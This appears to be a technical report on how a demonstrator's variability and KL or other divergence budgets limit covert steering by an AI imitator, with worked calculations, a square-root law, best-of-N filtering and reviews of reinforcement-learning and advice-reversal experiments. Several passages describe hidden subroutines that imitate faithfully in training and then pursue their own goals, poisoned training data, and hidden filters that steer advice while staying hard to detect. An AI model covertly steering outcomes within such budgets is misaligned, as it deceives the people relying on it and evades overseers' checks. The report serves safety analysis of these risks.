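# How the variability of human behaviour limits covert steering by an AI that imitates it

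## Imitators, demonstrators and the claim about entropy

Imitation learning builds an AI system from examples of behaviour. People drive a car, answer customers or write text, and a learning algorithm uses the record of what they did in each situation to adjust a model until its output resembles theirs. Early uses included self-driving cars and helicopter flight. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also treats training a language model on human text as imitation learning.

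The people who supply the examples are the demonstrator, and the system that learns from them is the imitator. No imitator matches its demonstrator exactly, which raises the question of whether it could use the mismatch to push events in some direction while still appearing to behave like the people it copies. A natural guess is that it has more room to do this when those people's behaviour varies more. A departure stands out if they nearly always do the same thing, but seems easier to hide if they choose among many acceptable options, as people do when writing a letter.

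In the theory, the demonstrator and the imitator are both policies, meaning that each gives every possible action a probability in each situation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. For each restaurant, she decides on four yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. Her clients like variety, so she says yes to some features a third of the time and to others two thirds of the time. For a particular client, she says yes to a few features every time. She works from intuition and could not write these probabilities down, but an imitator has to reproduce them.

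### Entropy, divergence and budgets

Entropy puts a number on how much a policy varies. If the demonstrator takes action a with probability p(a), the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a).

The term −ln p(a) is the surprise of an action, which is zero if the action was certain and large if it was rare. Entropy is the average surprise, measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a choice among 1,000 equally likely sentences has an entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. For the travel agent, a feature that she always grants has an entropy of zero, and one that she grants one time in three has an entropy of 0.64 nats (own arithmetic).

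The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two policies. With p for the demonstrator and q for the imitator,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)].

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the imitator's probability for an action to the demonstrator's, averaged over the actions that the imitator takes. If the demonstrator is a fair coin and the imitator is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.02 nats per toss (own arithmetic). This version is called reverse KL; forward KL averages over the demonstrator's actions instead and can give a very different number. When the imitator is acting, reverse KL is also the expected amount of evidence its actions give an observer that they come from the imitator rather than the demonstrator.

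A divergence budget is an upper limit, either imposed or proved, on how far an imitator diverges from a reference policy. The reference policy is either the demonstrator's own probabilities or a model's estimate of them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) imposed a budget in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward) to play a teacher in a chat. They built the network so that its divergence from the original model over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. Ten nats is a large budget, because e^10 is about 22,000, which is enough to make certain something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses learning theory to prove a bound on the forward KL from an expert to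 its learned copy. The main terms of the bound shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

Steering means changing the probabilities of actions so as to move some outcome in a chosen direction. Influence is the expected outcome under the imitator minus the expected outcome under the demonstrator. If a financial adviser recommends the riskier of two funds in half of her letters, and her imitator recommends it in 55% of its letters, the imitator's influence on that outcome is five percentage points. Steering is covert if it is hard to distinguish from the demonstrator's ordinary behaviour, given what an observer knows and how much the observer sees.

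### Why the copy is never exact

Developers usually train an imitator on log loss, the average negative log probability it assigns to what the demonstrator did. This loss is the sum of the demonstrator's entropy and the forward KL. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, state that the lowest loss a language model can reach is the conditional entropy of the text, the entropy of the next word given the words before it. That minimum depends only on the data, and any loss above it comes from mismatch between the model and the data.

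Some of the mismatch comes from finite data. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that a model can use an earlier word only if the training set is large enough for the correlation between words that far apart to rise above sampling noise. More text lets the model use words from further back, so they predict that the excess loss falls as a power of the number of training tokens and reaches zero only in the limit of infinite data. The prediction held well over the range they tested, with models trained from scratch on two text collections.

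A model's limited capacity also adds to the mismatch. The usual formula for a language model's loss, which *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) takes as its starting point, is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the irreducible loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At very large scale, E is much larger than the other two terms. The average mismatch per word can therefore become small, but it doesn't vanish at any finite size.

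Much of the theory excludes the capacity problem by assumption. Foster and colleagues mostly assume that the class of models under consideration contains the expert's exact policy. Under that assumption, if the expert never varies, the rate at which the copy disagrees with the expert falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The work on the travel agent makes the same assumption, but acknowledges that a computational model of a person will always differ from the person.

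The size of the mismatch matters less if nobody knows what form it takes. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from the blog of the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, illustrates this with a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human succeeds in 95% of trials, in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. The trainer wants this slow success rather than a failure, but the robot can fail in almost exactly the human way, so a robot that fails every time is the best imitation by several natural standards: it has the highest chance of doing the same thing as the human, it is the hardest to tell apart from the human, and it minimises the KL divergence. Always failing gives a reverse KL divergence of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, while a slow success, which the human never produces, makes the divergence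 infinite (own arithmetic).

Christiano concludes that the results of imitation depend on how a system approximates behaviour that it cannot match. The robot is extremely limited, whereas an imitator of text can print any sentence that a person can. But it still has to get the probabilities right, and two imitators with the same divergence can get them wrong in different ways. Their errors have much influence only if they all favour the same direction, rather than scattering and largely cancelling out.

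### Why a good imitator looks safe

A copycat is appealing because, as Christiano puts it, it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this idea to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept the extinction of everyone else. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be a very bad imitation on both counts, and "easily distinguishable" from any person. But an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so anyone who thinks it would still cause a catastrophe needs to explain carefully how.

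Christiano had used a similar idea in a follow-up essay on Arbital, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. He describes a game in which an evaluator guesses whether a human or an AI produced a piece of work. If the evaluator can recognise catastrophic consequences, those consequences reveal that the work came from an AI, so an AI trained to fool the evaluator has an incentive to avoid them. He also warns that practical systems may be able to manipulate a user without being able to imitate one.

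Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six opposing arguments, most of which involve a hidden subroutine with its own goals. In one, the subroutine imitates faithfully during training and pursues its goal afterwards. They reply that training gives such a subroutine no reason to form beliefs about a world that outlasts the current computation. They add that further training would replace a component whose only job is to approve the imitation with something simpler, though they do not call this second reply conclusive. They offer reassurance only about imitators, and regard reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained for competence rather than human likeness, as a real danger.

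One can object that nobody has ever had the option of total control, so the record of human behaviour holds no evidence of what people would do with it. This weakens the argument when it is applied to an imitator with powers far beyond any person's, but the argument seems strong to me when the imitator's powers are roughly human.

The argument does not cover influence made up of choices that a human might well have made. In the adviser example, she could have signed any of the letters in favour of the riskier fund, and the imitator's lean amounts to only 0.005 nats per letter. Over a million letters, that lean still means 50,000 extra recommendations (own arithmetic).

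The formal results also leave room for steering by ordinary choices. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. They prove that if the true policy is among the candidate models, then with high probability an event that would have been extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. In 20 simulated runs of the travel agency, each 32,768 steps long, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left. But the theorem concerns rare events, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda write that a rise from a 1% chance to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. That is sensible for a catastrophe, but steering by ordinary choices would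 consist entirely of shifts like the one from 1% to 2%.

### The claim

How much could such shifts achieve? The claim about entropy offers an answer in three premises and a conclusion.

1. A divergence budget limits how far an imitator can reweight the demonstrator's probabilities.
2. Reweighting moves an outcome only where the demonstrator's choices already vary.
3. Entropy measures that variation.

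So the entropy of the demonstrator's choices sets the room for steering.

An imitator that reweights the demonstrator's behaviour multiplies the probability of each action by some factor. Reverse KL is the average logarithm of that factor over the imitator's actions, so no finite KL budget lets the imitator take an action that the demonstrator never takes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer KL to other measures when safety is at stake. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) treats the same property as a difficulty, because it can make the divergence between an expert and a copy infinite.

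The second premise is true at the extreme, where one action has all the probability, leaving nothing to reweight. In the travel agency example, a client leaves once the evidence that his restaurants are being chosen to suit someone else's preferences reaches 100 to 1. For a client whose restaurants always have a Michelin star, one without a star is enough. If he gets vegetarian menus slightly too often, the evidence takes many nights to build up. The third premise is the doubtful one, because a thousand ways of saying the same thing have 6.9 nats of entropy if they are equally likely, but they all have the same consequence.

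The claim is about what an imitator could do, and doesn't assume that it has aims. A lean towards the riskier fund might come from a developer who put it there, an attacker who tampered with the training data, or an accident in the choice of examples. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right about all six arguments, that would not settle how much effect a lean can have.

Two tasks show the contrast that the claim predicts. In the first, a clerk copies an eight-digit account number onto a payment form. Suppose she gets exactly one digit wrong once in 1,000 times and makes no other errors, with all 72 possible errors equally likely. Her entropy is then about 0.012 nats, and an imitator that wrote one particular wrong number every time would have a reverse KL of 11.2 nats. No finite budget would allow the imitator to write a number with two wrong digits, because she never does. In the second task,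 the clerk writes a letter of advice. If a single sentence has 1,000 equally likely forms, it has more than 500 times the entropy of the whole account number. An imitator that always opened with the risks, as she does in one letter out of three, would have a reverse KL of only 1.1 nats (own arithmetic throughout).

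## How much influence a divergence budget buys

For the clerk who writes letters, always opening with the risks uses 1.1 nats. Setting a divergence budget requires the opposite calculation, which finds how far an imitator could push an outcome with at most B nats. For reverse KL, this maximum can be calculated exactly, and for small budgets it reduces to a short formula.

### The best use of a budget

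The function f assigns each action a a number f(a) for the outcome it leads to. In the adviser's case, f could be 1 for a letter that recommends the riskier fund and 0 for any other letter. The expected outcome is the average of f, weighted by p for the demonstrator and by q for the imitator. The problem is to find the q with the most influence among those with divergence KL(q ‖ p) of at most B.

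The solution multiplies each of the demonstrator's probabilities by exp(λf(a)) and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

q_λ(a) = p(a) exp(λf(a)) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = Σ p(a) exp(λf(a)).

The number λ controls how far the imitator shifts probability towards actions with a high f. At λ = 0 it copies the demonstrator exactly, and the shift grows with λ. The best imitator uses the λ at which the divergence equals B.

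To see why nothing does better, take any rival imitator q and write out its divergence from q_λ:

KL(q ‖ q_λ) = KL(q ‖ p) − λE_q[f] + ln Z(λ),

where E_q[f] is the rival's expected outcome. A KL divergence is never negative, so

E_q[f] ≤ [KL(q ‖ p) + ln Z(λ)] / λ.

For q_λ itself, the two sides are equal. A rival with the same divergence or less therefore can't reach a higher expected outcome.

Suppose the adviser chooses equally often among a cautious fund, a mixed fund and a risky fund, with risk scores of 0, 1 and 2. With exp(λ) = 1.2, the imitator multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 1.2 and 1.44. After rescaling, it recommends the funds in 27%, 33% and 40% of its letters. The average risk score rises from 1 to 1.12, for a divergence of 0.011 nats per letter (own arithmetic). Two letters that recommend the same fund get the same multiplier, so their relative frequency doesn't change.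 The imitator uses none of its divergence budget to change the adviser's tone or favourite phrases.

Developers already use this formula for other purposes in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. They reward a language model for outputs that people prefer and subtract a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy under this penalty is the original model multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the reward. This is the same reweighting, with r as f and λ = 1/β. They interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text or texts with the highest reward. Ordinary preference training and optimal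 steering are the same operation, and differ only in who chose f and why.

### The square-root law

To calculate the influence of a small push, we need only the outcome's average μ and variance σ² under the demonstrator. The standard deviation σ is the outcome spread, which measures how much the outcome varies when the demonstrator acts as usual.

1. Expanding the logarithm of Z for small λ gives ln Z(λ) ≈ λμ + λ²σ²/2.
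2. The imitator's expected outcome is the derivative of ln Z(λ), which is about μ + λσ². The influence is therefore about λσ².
3. The divergence is λ times the expected outcome, minus ln Z(λ). The terms in μ cancel, which leaves about λ²σ²/2.
4. Setting this equal to B gives λ ≈ √(2B)/σ, and so

influence ≈ σ√(2B) = √(2Bσ²).

In the three-fund example, the variance is 2/3 and the budget is 0.011 nats, so the formula gives an influence of 0.12, which matches the direct calculation. If the outcome is normally distributed under the demonstrator, the approximations in the first three steps become exact and the law holds for a budget of any size.

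Possible influence grows with the square root of the divergence budget, so a small budget allows more steering than its size suggests. A budget of 0.0001 nats can move an outcome by 1.4% of its spread, and a budget 100 times larger can move it only ten times as far (own arithmetic). Better training reduces the divergence, but a developer has to cut it to a hundredth to cut an imitator's possible influence to a tenth.

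Korbak and colleagues note that when Bai and colleagues (2022) trained a model on human feedback, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that the Bayesian interpretation didn't yet explain this. The law above would explain it if rewards under the original model were close to normally distributed.

The demonstrator's variability enters the formula only through σ, the spread of the outcome that someone wants to move, and not through entropy. For a single yes-or-no choice, the variance is p(1 − p), which, like entropy, is zero when the choice is certain and largest at p = 1/2. The claim about entropy therefore puts demonstrators in the right order in this case, but it doesn't necessarily give the right size for the differences between them.

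### Common choices and rare ones

With a budget of 0.01 nats for a single choice, the AI can raise the probability of an option that the demonstrator picks half the time to 57%, and that of an option she picks once in 1,000 times to 0.8%. The table adds two more cases, the estimate from the square-root law, and the divergence needed to make the option certain. All figures here and in the table are this report's own calculations.

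| Demonstrator's probability | Entropy of the choice (nats) | Highest probability for 0.01 nats | Estimate from the square-root law | Cost of certainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 14.5% | 14.2% | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 0.82% | 0.55% | 6.9 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000015 | 0.16% | 0.014% | 13.8 |

The claim holds when influence is measured in percentage points, since the even choice moves by seven points and the one-in-1,000 choice by less than one. But the even choice has 88 times the entropy of the one-in-1,000 choice and allows only ten times the influence.

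The square-root law is accurate for the even choice but predicts too small an increase for the rare ones. It assumes a small λ, whereas raising a one-in-1,000 option to 0.8% takes a λ of about 2.1, which multiplies the odds by eight. The error grows with rarity. An option the demonstrator picks once in a million times can become more than 1,500 times as frequent for the same 0.01 nats, about 11 times the frequency the law predicts. The divergence stays this small because the imitator can behave almost normally in more than 99.8% of cases and deviate sharply only in the rest. Other measures of divergence treat rare actions differently.

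Low entropy is therefore less reassuring than it seems. If the outcome is the share of letters that recommend some fund, a rise from 0.1% to 0.8% is negligible. But if each extra letter does 100 times as much damage as a lean towards the riskier fund, the choice with almost no entropy gives the imitator ten times more influence than the coin toss does (own arithmetic). The stakes affect f, and so the outcome spread, but not the entropy.

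Forcing an action costs more than making it likelier. An imitator that always takes action a has only one term in its reverse KL, so the divergence is

ln [1 / p(a)] = −ln p(a).

The divergence needed to make an action certain is the negative log of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. Always getting heads from a fair coin requires 0.69 nats, always choosing a one-in-1,000 option requires 6.9, and each further tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3. A budget of 0.01 nats can make an action certain only if the demonstrator already takes it at least 99% of the time. If several actions would serve equally well, the imitator can choose among them in the demonstrator's own proportions, and the divergence then depends only on their combined probability.

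### A ceiling for larger budgets

The square-root law is an approximation, and the rare options show that it can be too low. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves a limit that holds for every budget, as long as the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy. Roughly, this means that extreme rewards are no more common than they would be under some normal distribution. The exact condition is that there is a number s² such that, for every λ,

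ln E_p[exp(λ(f − μ))] ≤ λ²s²/2.

Under this condition, any policy with a finite divergence from the reference satisfies

|influence| ≤ √(2s² KL(q ‖ p)).

The proof starts from the inequality that showed exponential reweighting to be optimal. Subtracting μ from both sides and applying the tail condition shows that the influence is at most B/λ + λs²/2 for every positive λ. This bound is smallest at λ = √(2B)/s, where it equals s√(2B).

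The limit resembles the square-root law, but s² measures the tails and can be much larger than the variance. For the coin, both are 1/4. For the one-in-1,000 option, the variance is 0.001, while the smallest s² that satisfies the condition is about 0.072. At 0.01 nats, the theorem therefore allows an influence of up to 3.8 percentage points, but no imitator can achieve more than 0.7 (own arithmetic). The theorem is correct in both cases, but its limit is close to the achievable maximum only for the coin.

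*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler limit that requires no knowledge of the demonstrator. If rewards lie between zero and some maximum R, the gain is at most R√(KL/2). For any yes-or-no outcome and a budget of 0.01 nats, the limit is 7.1 percentage points, almost exactly what an imitator can achieve on an even choice. So an even choice is essentially the worst case for a yes-or-no outcome, and knowing more about the demonstrator can only lower the limit.

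Mroueh points out that a better algorithm can't break the limit, because it depends only on the reward's tails under the reference policy. Fatter tails, which sums of money often have, raise the limit. For a wider class of rewards, which he calls sub-gamma, the limit has an additional term that grows proportionally to the divergence. For large budgets, the variance alone therefore doesn't determine how far an outcome can be shifted. With the budget of 10 nats per conversation from the experiment with the simulated teacher, an outcome with a normal distribution can be shifted by 4.5 times its standard deviation, and one with an exponential distribution, in which large values are more common, by 12.6 times (own arithmetic).

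These limits apply to the quantity that the imitator, or whoever trained it, is maximising, which may be a poor stand-in for the real goal. Mroueh distinguishes a learned proxy reward from the "golden" reward that it approximates. If the proxy increasingly overestimates the golden reward as a policy moves away from the reference, part of the gain is lost, and the golden reward can eventually fall. Anyone who steers by text would face the same problem. An AI imitating an adviser might have a precise divergence budget and still waste much of it on sentences that only seem likely to persuade a client.

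### Steering by choosing among drafts

An imitator can also steer without any change to its network. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N outputs from the reference policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. A developer might use this to pick the most helpful of 16 replies. But a hidden filter could pick the reply most favourable to a particular fund, and the reference policy would still have written every reply that was sent.

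Mroueh proves that the reverse KL of best-of-N is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N,

under weak assumptions about the score. For N = 16, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. The divergence reaches this value if there are infinitely many possible outputs, each with its own score, and the scores have a continuous distribution without gaps. If many outputs tie, it is lower.

For a normally distributed score, the best of 16 drafts is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Exponential reweighting with the same 1.84 nats would give 1.92, so the filter gets 92% of the largest possible gain (own arithmetic). Aminian and colleagues also study a softer version, which picks one of the N drafts at random with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 the choice is an ordinary sample from the reference policy, and as β grows the method approaches best-of-N. A steerer could use β to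 keep the divergence as low as needed, but Aminian and colleagues recommend the soft version because it exploits the errors in an inaccurate score less, which reduces the harm they cause.

Suppose that the reference policy produces the same output 99% of the time, like a clerk who almost always copies an account number correctly. In about 85% of cases (0.99^16), all 16 drafts will be that output, and the filter will have nothing to choose between. In the other 15%, at least one draft is different, and a filter that scores deviations highly would send it. Deviations become 15 times as frequent, for a divergence of only 0.27 nats if all deviations score alike. An imitator that could reweight the probabilities directly and use the full 1.84 nats would deviate in 55% of cases. A filter would need about 79 drafts to match that (own arithmetic).

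The number of drafts a filter needs grows exponentially with the divergence. To reach 10 nats, it would need around 60,000 drafts for every conversation (own arithmetic). Large divergence budgets are therefore mainly a concern when someone has trained the preference into the network, which then doesn't have to search through drafts when it is used.

### Entropy and scores in reinforcement learning

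Research on reasoning models seems at first to offer direct evidence that entropy pays for influence. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. They compared the score R on separate test problems with the entropy H, which is the model's average entropy per token on the training prompts. As training went on, entropy fell and scores rose along a curve that they fitted with two coefficients:

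R = −a exp(H) + b.

The quantity exp(H) is roughly the number of next tokens the model is effectively choosing among. According to the fit, the score rises linearly as this number falls towards one. At H = 0 the score is b − a, which Cui and colleagues regard as a ceiling. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the gain in score.

The fit can't confirm the claim about demonstrators. That claim concerns the entropy of the fixed policy from which divergence is measured, whereas H is the entropy of the model in training, measured repeatedly as the model changes. Cui and colleagues also set the penalty on KL divergence to zero by default, so their models were trained without a divergence budget.

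Exponential reweighting would often produce a similar pattern even if entropy had no causal role. As an imitator pushes a fair coin towards always landing heads, the share of heads rises and the entropy falls from 0.69 nats to zero. But if it raises the probability of a rare option from 0.1% to 0.8%, the outcome improves and the entropy also rises, from 0.008 to 0.047 nats (own arithmetic). In Cui and colleagues' theory, rewarding an already probable action reduces entropy, while rewarding a rare one increases it. Entropy fell in their experiments because the models' favourite answers tended to be the good ones.

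Later experiments showed that accuracy can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics and added a bonus for entropy whenever it dropped below its starting level. The entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on competition problems kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed. Across seven benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average score ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on a test of following instructions. If higher scores always required lower entropy, the correlation would have been negative on every benchmark.

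In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded models by coin toss, regardless of their answers. Clipping, a standard limit on how much one training step can change a token's probability, made the models' entropy fall. Scores sometimes improved, but the researchers found that lower entropy didn't guarantee an improvement and concluded that it wasn't the cause. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) deliberately raised and lowered entropy by adjusting the clipping limits during training. They report better scores from schedules that let entropy rise for part of the run, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has a fixed stock of entropy that it can only use up.

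The relationship also changes during training. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) describes a first stage in which scores rise quickly and entropy falls, followed by a plateau with only marginal gains. Some of the variety lost in the first stage consisted of defects, such as garbled text, answers in the wrong format and sudden switches of language. Removing these defects lowers entropy and raises the score, but has little to do with choosing among acceptable options.

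*LightReasoner* (2025) cites work by Yue and colleagues for the observation that pretrained models with higher initial entropy tend to perform better after reinforcement learning. This finding concerns the starting policy, so it is closer to the claim about demonstrators, but it is a second-hand report of a correlation between models. The models may also differ in size and training data, and their scores after unrestricted training don't measure the influence available within a fixed budget. The derivation from reverse KL supports the claim much better than any of these experiments.

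### A budget around a model's usual advice

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) uses a KL budget to describe commercial AI systems. In Park's setting, a company buys access to a language model and asks it for advice. The model's baseline in each situation is the probability distribution over its recommendations when the question is neutral. The behavioural feasible set contains every distribution whose reverse KL from the baseline is at most κ nats. The vendor's training determines κ, and the company's prompts can move the model within the set but not beyond it.

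Park calculates how large κ must be before the model can reverse its advice. If the model favours an option with probability p₀, bringing it down to an even chance takes

−½ ln [4p₀(1 − p₀)] nats.

Making the unlikely option win about half the time takes 0.51 nats of divergence if the baseline probability of the likely option is 90%, 1.61 nats if it is 99% and 2.76 nats if it is 99.9%. Making the unlikely option win every time would take 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9 nats (own arithmetic), so a steerer who needs only an even chance uses well under half as much divergence.

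To test the idea, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the levels or halt production and look for the source. Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral terms, and 50 more times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as imminent bankruptcy. Park counted a reversal when a model that favoured the cautious or ethical option in neutral terms chose it less than half the time under pressure.

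Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, reversed in 20 of 30 eligible cases before its developer trained it to follow instructions, and in 5 of 57 afterwards. The two versions share an architecture, so the later training probably explains the difference. That training also made the model's baseline more one-sided. Among the 19 dilemmas in which the trained version favoured the cautious option, reversals became less common as the required κ increased, from two of the four dilemmas with the lowest required κ to none of the nine with the highest. These results fit the claim that a demonstrator or model whose behaviour varies less is harder to steer, although the groups are very small.

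The two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the cautious option in all 50 neutral trials of every dilemma, so by that measure neither had any variety. Yet GPT-5 mini reversed in 15 of 60 cases and Claude in only one. They may have different budgets, or different baselines that 50 trials couldn't tell apart. Fifty identical answers are compatible with a true probability of choosing the cautious option as low as 93%, for which a reversal needs only 0.66 nats. Park doesn't observe κ directly and treats the thresholds as diagnostic, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

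A response to pressure can also be part of the baseline rather than a departure from it. A manager who would normally advise halting production might change her advice if she learned that the firm was about to go bankrupt. The reference policy for an imitator of that manager is what she would do in the same crisis, so an imitator that changed its advice as she would change hers would use none of its divergence budget.

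## Why the answer depends on how divergence is measured

Park's budget, like every other budget in the calculations so far, was a reverse KL divergence. Such a budget rules out anything the demonstrator never does, so an imitator of a perfectly predictable person has no room to steer. This is the best case for the claim about entropy, but the result depends on the choice of measure. Some other common measures let an imitator with a small budget do things its demonstrator never does.

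### Five budgets and two demonstrators

Consider a clerk who copies account numbers without ever making a mistake, so her entropy is zero. Someone has trained her imitator to send as many payments as possible to an accomplice, within a budget of 0.01 per payment. For comparison, take the adviser who recommends the riskier of two funds in half of her letters, and an imitator trained to recommend it more often. With p and q as before, the budget could limit any of five quantities:

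- Reverse KL, the measure used so far, is the average log-ratio over the imitator's actions.
- Forward KL is Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)], the average log-ratio over the demonstrator's actions.
- Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions.
- Chi-squared is Σ [q(a) − p(a)]² / p(a), which counts a squared difference more heavily if the demonstrator rarely takes the action.
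- A ratio cap limits q(a) / p(a) for every action separately, in this case to 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

The table gives the largest possible influence in percentage points, and adds an option that the demonstrator picks once in 1,000 times (own arithmetic).

| Budget | Option she never picks | Option she picks once in 1,000 times | Option she picks half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL of 0.01 | 0 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
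| Forward KL of 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Total variation of 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chi-squared of 0.01 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ratio cap of 1/0.99 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

A budget of 0.01 isn't equally strict under every measure, so the useful comparison is along each row.

For the clerk, the zeros come from dividing by p(a). She never writes the accomplice's number, so reverse KL, chi-squared and the ratio become infinite if the imitator gives that number any positive probability. Forward KL averages only over actions she takes, and she takes only one, so it reduces to −ln q(correct number). A budget of 0.01 lets the probability of the correct number fall to e^−0.01, or 99.0%, and the other 1.0% can go to the accomplice's number. Under total variation, the same budget lets the imitator move one percentage point of probability from any option to any other.

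For the adviser, let d be the increase above one half. The reverse KL entry is the rise to 57.1% calculated earlier. Forward KL is −½ ln(1 − 4d²), which reaches 0.01 at d = 0.070, a rise to 57.0%. Chi-squared is 4d², which reaches 0.01 at d = 0.05, a rise to 55%. The ratio cap allows a rise to 0.5/0.99, or 50.5%.

Under reverse KL, the AI's influence therefore depends heavily on the demonstrator's entropy, falling from seven points to zero as the demonstrator becomes perfectly predictable. Chi-squared and the ratio cap behave similarly. Entropy matters less under forward KL, where one point of influence remains, and doesn't matter under total variation.

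Forward KL is infinite if the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator sometimes takes. Any finite limit on forward KL would therefore rule out an imitator that always recommended the riskier fund, even though its reverse KL is only 0.69 nats.

### What log loss leaves open

Training on log loss reduces forward KL. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models with human feedback, explains that the direction of the KL depends on where the samples come from. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL, the lecture explains, because it samples from the model rather than from people's examples. An imitator trained only on log loss is therefore constrained by forward KL, under which a demonstrator's predictability gives less protection than it does under reverse KL.

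Forward KL also puts a floor under the possible influence. Suppose the imitator acts exactly like the demonstrator with probability e^−B and otherwise takes whichever action has the best outcome for the person steering. Its forward KL is at most B, whoever the demonstrator is, so with a budget of B the largest possible influence is at least

(1 − e^−B) × (best outcome − demonstrator's average outcome).

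Making the demonstrator more predictable can't push the maximum below this floor. If she is perfectly predictable, the floor is also the ceiling.

The clerk is perfectly predictable, so an imitator can differ from her only by sometimes writing a number that she would never write. With a forward KL of 0.01 nats per payment, it does so in about 1% of payments. Over 100 payments the forward KL adds up to one nat, so the chance of at least one wrong number is 1 − e^−1, or about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% over a million payments would require a forward KL of about 0.00000001 nats per payment (own arithmetic).

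Forward KL depends only on how often the imitator writes the correct number, so it counts random slips the same as payments to an accomplice. A developer who looked only at the log loss could not tell them apart.

A second budget around the trained model doesn't fix this. Developers who use a KL penalty usually measure it from a base model, which itself only approximates people. Cohen and colleagues prove that the divergence between the trusted policy and the base model can be small, and so can the divergence between the base model and the final policy, while the divergence between the final policy and the trusted one is infinite. In their example, the trusted policy never takes some action, the base model takes it with a small probability ε/2, and the final policy is identical to the base model. The forward KL from the trusted policy to the base model is then less than ε and the reverse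 KL between the final policy and the base model is zero, but the reverse KL between the final policy and the trusted one is infinite.

Steering makes the gap larger. If a forward KL of 0.01 nats from the clerk leads the base model to send 1% of payments to the accomplice, another 0.01 nats of reverse KL is enough to raise that share to 2.7%. Making a payment to the accomplice certain would take 4.6 nats (own arithmetic), less than half of the smaller budget in the experiment with the simulated teacher.

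### Can an imitator learn under reverse KL?

Training on reverse KL from the start might be better, and *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) examines what this requires. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A student with limited capacity often can't reproduce everything the teacher does. Forward KL encourages the student to cover the teacher's full range of responses, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on those it can reproduce and discourages responses the teacher would be unlikely to produce.

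Their guarantees have the form

KL(student ‖ teacher) ≤ C₁ × (lowest reverse KL of any candidate) + C₂ × ln(N/δ) / T,

where N is the number of candidate students, T is the number of complete episodes in the training data and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The two coefficients depend on what the teacher reveals. If it gives its probabilities for every action at each step, both grow in proportion to a number that limits how unevenly a student's divergence can be spread across episodes. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and that the rate is the same whether the student or the teacher generates the episodes.

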